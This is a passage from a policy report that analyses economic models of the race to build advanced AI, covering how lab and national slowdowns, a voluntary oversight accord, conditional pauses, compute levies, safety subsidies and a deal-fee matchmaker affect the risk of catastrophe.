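The next table shows what happens when one, two or all three of Gan's labs adopt the 0.06% research share. Gan reports the risk for one lab and for three. The row for two labs is an estimate interpolated from the published results, and the chances of winning are calculated with Gan's formula.

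| Labs that slow down | Chance of catastrophe | Each restrained lab's chance of the prize | Each other lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – | 33% |
| One | 57% | 1% | 49% |
| Two | about 17% | 7% | 86% |
| Three | 6% | 33% | – |

When one of the three labs slows down, the other two cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%. The restrained lab almost certainly loses the prize, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even though everyone is more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff more than doubles. A rule that binds all three would more than triple every lab's payoff, but each lab would do better still by secretly speeding up, so a voluntary promise wouldn't hold.

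How rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. Gan finds that with N labs and a prize of Π, rivals slow down too if Π/B is more than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is less. With three labs and a prize of three times B, the two quantities are equal, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about the effect of a single firm slowing down. In their model, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental work. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary of the findings by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work. Their firms can move resources from speed to safety, while Gan's labs can't, which may explain part of the difference. Neither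 paper measures how real companies respond.

Both papers find that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tries, from one lab to five.

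Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that in a large enough market, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Such firms could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone while refusing to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh report that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

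### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
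- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It covers most of the leading American developers but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model a lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The three labs still put half of their compute into research.

This conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan represents the accord. The model doesn't include the audits themselves, so it leaves out any delay that a critical audit might cause. Better oversight could also make AI safer at a given speed, although Gan finds that even compulsory safety spending would do much less than a common rule on research.

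The signatories said it might make sense to turn the four steps into law. A law would make the oversight binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed. A pact on speed among the companies themselves could conflict with competition law, and even the accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A government that wanted a common speed limit would probably have to impose it.

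### Handing the lead to a rival country

The most common objection to a national limit is that another country would carry on. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts it as "if we don't build it, then they will". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after public figures called for a ban.

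The row for two labs in the table above roughly illustrates the tradeoff between reducing risk and losing the prize. Suppose the two restrained labs are American and the third is Chinese. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 17%, but the Chinese lab wins the prize 86% of the time. The risk falls so far partly because the Chinese lab slows down too. With its rivals far behind, it has little to gain from more speed and still wants to survive. If it kept half of its compute in research anyway, the risk would be about 39%.

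Under Gan's assumptions, the American labs would be better off than in a three-way race, because survival matters more to them than the prize. A government that thought losing to China was almost as bad as a catastrophe would disagree. The example also treats the three labs as equals, but an American lead would give the United States some time to slow down before anyone overtook it.

If that lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a national limit could work for a few months but not for years. It would also slow Chinese companies that copy American ones, but by less as the lead shrinks.

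Another reply is that winning a dangerous race may not be in a country's interest. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Whether racing benefits a country depends mainly on the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the value of a safe victory, which is 1.

In a simplified version of the model, the countries are equal, winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth nothing, and a country that races is sure to beat one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. A country that breaks the pause gets 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from a catastrophe, so it gains only if C is less than about 2.3. A catastrophe three times as bad as victory is good would therefore be enough to make each country pause if the other did.

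The result is very sensitive to the risk. If a government believed the risk was 1% instead of 15%, it would prefer to keep a mutual pause only if C were more than 49. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% based on surveys of experts, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They argue that governments' beliefs about the danger matter more than its true size, and that concern is rising.

Even if C is high, a country in this example should still race if it expects its rival to race, because pausing alone would guarantee defeat without removing any of the danger. Roussel and colleagues call this a problem of trust, because both countries prefer a mutual pause but each fears being the only one to stop. They also find cases in which the leader pauses and the weaker country races to overtake it. In those cases, an international rule would mainly need to bind the weaker country.

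Tan's *The Suicide Region* treats the same rivalry as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first. Tan uses this to explain why the United States and China are investing faster even as they acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. *Against Racing to AGI* concludes, more hopefully, that racing is in nobody's interest because seeking international cooperation is a better option. The models support that view only if the danger is high enough and the other side is willing to cooperate.

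### Rivals who can watch each other

The labs in Gan's model can't punish a rival that speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it. A firm can race or "pace" itself by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

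Suppose that racing instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to the growth of a firm's own profits and takes 10 points off its rival's. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's conditions give three possibilities:

- If the risk is below 10% a year, the firms race. When both race, the profits of each grow 10 points faster, which more than makes up for the risk.
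- If the risk is between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing are stable. The firms prefer to pace together, but each would race against a rival that was going to race anyway.
- If the risk is above 20%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

So when the danger is high enough, two firms might restrain themselves without a government to bind them. When the danger is moderate, they may need only a reason to expect restraint from each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they assume that everyone knows the safety threshold and the size of the risk, and real rivals disagree about both.

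Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the same example, with a discount rate of 30% a year and safety advancing at half the top speed of AI, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the delay in seeing a rival's progress that pacing can survive. The formula implies a delay of about three years if the risk is 15% a year, but only about six months if it is 11%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies, such as staff from the AI testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

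Rivals also need some trust in each other. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that each firm fears its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. If that fear is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes.

Firms can need little trust in each other to stop racing when the danger is extreme. In one example, disaster would strike after an average of one year of racing, and a firm would take an average of two years to learn that its rival had stopped. The formulas imply that stopping becomes possible once each firm sees at least a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. If disaster would take 20 months on average, the threshold rises to about 38%, because a firm that stops alone then gives up more.

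Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. A firm has more reason to stop first if its rival will soon see this and follow. But each firm may also be tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. Agreeing on a date for stopping, with inspectors in place beforehand, could reduce this problem.

A national limit could also be conditional. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one way to sustain pacing is for each firm to race again if the other breaks away. A government could likewise let its limit lapse if a rival country failed to adopt a similar one by a set date. This would answer much of the objection that a limit hands the lead to the rival, as long as the government could detect the rival's progress before losing the lead.

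## Levying AI investment and paying for safety

A levy on AI investment would make racing more expensive and could raise money for safety research. Its effect on the race depends on what the government taxes and who receives the revenue. In a simple lottery contest, a 25% levy cuts each lab's effort by a fifth if the revenue leaves the contest, but has no effect if it goes to the winner. The main American proposals from 2026 would tax data centres, the use of AI models or company shares, but none would specifically tax the research that makes models more powerful.

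### What a government could tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, among others. Many of them aim to raise revenue or cover local costs, so they may do little to slow a race. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) looks more closely at what each kind of tax would apply to. The table draws partly on that analysis.

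| What is taxed | Does it reach a company's own research? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | Mostly not | Misses the training of new models |
| Purchases of computing time | Only if the company rents its computers | Companies can build their own data centres |
| Electricity and water | Yes | Also taxes ordinary computing |
| Chips | Yes | Companies can buy and use chips abroad |
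| Profits | Indirectly | Puts no price on any particular activity |
| Capability research | Yes | Hard to tell from safety research |

A token tax could even push companies towards research. If a company pays tax on the compute that serves customers but not on the compute it uses itself, it has a reason to keep more compute for its own use. But the tax would also lower its sales and leave it less money to invest, so the net effect is unclear.

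A tax on purchases of computing time covers both training and everyday use. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use as well, so that companies can't avoid the tax by building their own data centres. The tax would then have to be a fixed amount per unit, because internal use has no sale price. Electricity is easier to measure, since utilities already meter it.

Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the risks from very large models. However, if companies can deduct everything they spend on the race, the tax reduces their winnings and their costs by the same share, so their best level of effort doesn't change. A tax on models above a certain size would be more direct, but developers could restructure their models to stay just below that size.

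### The American proposals

Before the midterm elections, some progressives in Congress floated taxes on tokens and on data centres' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares to start a public fund. A one-time tax doesn't depend on what a company spends afterwards, so it wouldn't make further effort more expensive. Virginia approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

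Data centres became a major issue in the elections, and more proposals followed. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the committee that writes tax law. The draft would tax data centres' gross revenue at a rate not yet decided, with a higher rate for those used by the largest cloud companies. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a rate of 10%. These taxes could leave much of the research in company-owned data centres untaxed unless the law counts a company's own use as revenue.

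Several proposals would also stop data centres from using bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. This would make investment in computers more expensive, whether they were used for customers or research. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports an estimate that Senator Mark Warner's proposal would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, or 0.4% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were forecast to invest in 2026. Companies would pay more in the early years, because they could still deduct the spending later. Even so, the added cost seems too small to slow the race much.

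But even a small levy could pay for a lot of oversight. A 1% levy on those four companies' forecast investment would raise about $7 billion. Congress set aside at most $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Faivre and Cen also point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other AI rules could need more votes to pass the Senate.

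Companies might respond to a national levy by moving their computing abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that in November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres in other countries, but he gave no details. Such a tax would make relocation less attractive, but it wouldn't affect foreign rivals. In a lottery contest between two equal labs for a prize of 100, a 25% levy cuts total effort from 50 to 40 if both labs pay it. If only one pays, total effort falls to 44.4, and that lab's chance of winning falls from 50% to 44%.

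### Who gets the money back

The rest of a levy's effect comes from the rebate rule. If the same two labs are each charged 25% of what they spend on racing, each again adds effort until the value of one more unit equals the cost of that unit, including the levy and minus any refund. When both labs make an effort of e, that value is 25/e.

- **The revenue leaves the contest.** A unit of effort costs 1.25, so effort falls to 20, as under the 25% tax considered earlier.
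- **The labs split it equally.** Each lab gets back half of any extra levy it pays, so a unit costs 1.125 and effort is 22.2.
- **The winner gets it.** The revenue is a quarter of total effort, and a lab's chance of winning is its share of total effort. On average, each lab therefore gets back exactly what it paid. A unit costs 1 and effort is 25, as it would be without a levy.
- **The labs share it in proportion to their safety spending.** If both spend the same on safety, each gets half of the revenue, so effort is again 22.2 and the pool is 11.1. The labs also compete for shares of this pool, just as they compete for a prize in a lottery contest. Two equal contestants each spend a quarter of the prize, so each lab spends 2.8 on safety.

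These figures are illustrative and assume that the labs choose only once, gain nothing else from safety research and ignore the danger of a catastrophe. The table adds a fifth possibility, in which the government uses the revenue to buy safety research from people outside the labs.

| Use of the revenue | Each lab's effort | Total safety spending | Each lab's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 25 | 0 | 25 |
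| Leaves the contest | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Buys outside safety research | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Split equally | 22.2 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Added to the winner's prize | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Shared by safety spending | 22.2 | 5.6 | 25 |

Splitting the pool equally is the only rule here that saves the labs money, so they should prefer it. If the pool is shared according to safety spending, the labs are no better off than with no levy, because they spend the saving competing for refunds. Only half of the pool then pays for safety research, and the rest compensates the labs for the levy. With three equal labs, two thirds of the pool would go to safety, because competition for refunds would be stiffer.

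Using the levy to buy safety research directly costs the labs no more than sharing the revenue among them according to their safety spending, but it slows them further and pays for almost twice as much safety work. A government should therefore probably buy the research directly, unless outsiders would do it much less well. They might, because much safety research needs access to a lab's newest models. The government could then require labs to give outsiders access as a condition of operating, or pay researchers inside the labs to publish their results.

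A rebate for safety spending can also reward work a lab would have done anyway. If the law already required each lab in the example to spend 5 on safety, the rebate would not lead them to spend more, because one more unit of spending would return only about 0.56.

Labs would also have a reason to relabel capability research as safety work. Suppose half of what each lab reports as safety work is really capability research. Each lab would then report 5.6 of safety spending and 19.4 of effort, while the true figures stayed at 2.8 and 22.2. To a regulator, safety spending would appear to have doubled and racing to have slowed.

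### When the price of compute affects safety

A levy on all compute makes safety research more expensive too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) developed an early model of this problem in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. The labs compete on performance in a lottery contest, and if a disaster occurs, every lab loses the prize and possibly more.

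The model uses two equations:

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

p = B × X_p^β

Here s is the odds that a lab doesn't cause a disaster, p is its performance, and X_s and X_p are the compute it uses for safety and performance. A and B measure how productive the lab is at each. The exponents α and β describe how fast safety and performance improve with compute, and θ describes how fast better performance makes a system harder to keep safe.

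If a lab doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, doubling compute lowers the odds by 29% if θ is 2, but raises them by 19% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when labs are equal, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. They think a strong conflict between performance and safety is probably more likely, but say there is much less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does.

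They change the price of all of a lab's compute, but their equations can also show what happens if a levy or subsidy affects only one use. The next table assumes two equal labs, with α and β at 0.5, θ at 1, A at 10 and B at 1. If there is a disaster, the labs lose only the prize. Compute is scaled so that each lab's racing compute with no intervention is 100.

| Intervention | Racing compute | Safety compute | Chance of disaster |
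|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 38 | 26% |
| Levy doubles the price of all compute | 50 | 19 | 26% |
| Levy doubles the price of racing compute | 56 | 34 | 22% |
| Subsidy halves the price of safety compute | 113 | 67 | 22% |
| Both the racing levy and the safety subsidy | 62 | 58 | 18% |

The levy on all compute halves racing but doesn't make a disaster less likely, because safety work falls by the same proportion. The safety subsidy lowers the risk, but the labs also race 13% harder because they are more likely to survive to enjoy the prize. A levy on racing compute alone lowers the risk by as much and also slows the race. Combining this levy with the subsidy works best, and the levy would raise more than twice what the subsidy costs. These results depend on the government being able to distinguish racing compute from safety compute.

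Jensen and colleagues study subsidies in the form of discounts on compute, which a lab can use for anything. A very large discount for one lab can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and the lab is therefore free to concentrate on safety. But a small discount can increase the danger, because the lab uses some of it to race.

Choosing whom to subsidise is also difficult. When θ is high, giving a discount to the more productive lab is safer than giving the same discount to the weaker one, but giving no discount is safest. Helping the lab that expects greater harm from a disaster can backfire if its rival then cuts back on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically across many cases but did not prove them. They suggest that future research could study discounts given only to labs that commit to a certain level of safety.

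### Requiring every lab to do more safety research

A government could also require labs to devote a fixed share of their compute to safety. Gan tests this in the model of three racing labs described earlier, where safety normally gets 5% of compute.

| Required safety share | Research share when labs race | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on research |
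|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The labs offset about a quarter of the safety improvement by racing faster. Gan's equations imply that a 25% safety share would have lowered the risk to about 46% if the labs had kept their research share at 50%. The larger problem is that safety research still has too little time to work, and a common rule on research would give it more.

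Gan's assumptions may exaggerate how much the labs would speed up. Labs that devote 75% of their compute to research and 25% to safety have none left for customers. The model doesn't penalize them for this, but real labs need revenue from customers. Gan also assumes that five times as much safety compute makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If safety research benefited more from compute, the requirement would be more effective.

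A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines who should give up compute for safety when a regulator controls how a single lab divides it. If the regulator keeps research at 50%, takes compute for safety from customers and uses more of it early on, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. When the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

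Taking the compute from research instead also hurts customers, because it delays the finished technology. The delay does more harm if the research computers could start serving customers as soon as the research ended, and less if they are poorly suited to that work. In the main version of Gan's model, capability research becomes the less harmful source once it takes up more than about 64% of a lab's compute, even if customers could use all the freed computers. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This is some reason to levy research rather than sales to customers, although that spending may not all have gone to capability research.

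In the racing model, labs speed up, which weakens a requirement to do more safety research. The companion paper's model leaves out this effect because it has no rival labs. A government that required more safety research would do better to limit capability research as well.

### A fee on deals between labs

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a way to fund safety without a government mandate. A matchmaker would help rival labs share compute, data and research findings, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Labs would join voluntarily because finding and policing such deals on their own is expensive. The matchmaker would exclude any lab that later made secret deals without it.

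The fee is a corrective tax, meaning that it equals the harm a deal does to others. Sharing makes the labs faster, which leaves less time for safety research before they release a dangerous system. Kapelko sets the fee at

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

where λ is how fast safety research progresses, τ is the time it has before release, D is the damage from a disaster, k is how much a deal multiplies the labs' value, and μ is how fast that value grows. The last part of the formula is the time by which the deal brings release forward. The first part is the safety lost for each year of that time.

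Suppose λ is 0.1 a year, τ is five years and μ is 50% a year. A deal that makes two labs 1% more valuable then brings release forward by 0.04 years, or about two weeks. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee is $2.4 billion. Two labs worth $1 trillion each would together gain $20 billion from the deal, so they would be willing to pay the fee.

If a disaster would cost more than about $8.2 trillion, however, the fee would exceed the gain and the labs wouldn't make the deal. The world's annual output is more than $100 trillion, so a catastrophe that destroyed a tenth of one year's output would pass that threshold. Because the fee applies only to deals, the fund would then collect nothing and each lab would keep racing alone. The proposal therefore raises money most easily when the danger is moderate.

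The fee wouldn't rise automatically with the labs' value, because the formula doesn't include that value. Kapelko argues that it would, and that this would help the fund keep up with the race. The fee would be close to zero if safety research were making hardly any progress, because extra time would then achieve little.

Another problem is that alignment research can make AI more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded work has this effect, a bigger fund can't make up for it. A more exact version of the model implies that a very large fund can backfire even if only a little of the work has this effect. The matchmaker would therefore pay only for projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general capability. Kapelko acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how to separate alignment from capability in fields such as interpretability, the study of how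 models work internally.

A government could apply the same principle to capability research and make the levy compulsory, so it wouldn't depend on labs wanting to cooperate. The rate would depend on how much danger a month of extra speed adds. Gan's figures imply that if all the labs took one more month, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about 2.1 percentage points when the full-speed risk is 75%, and by about 1.3 points when it is 25%. If a catastrophe cost $100 trillion, a corrective levy would have to charge the industry between $1.3 trillion and $2.1 trillion for each month it saved. Even the lower figure is more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together were forecast to invest in all of 2026. A levy that high would probably stop most of the research it taxed, and a firm limit on research would be simpler.
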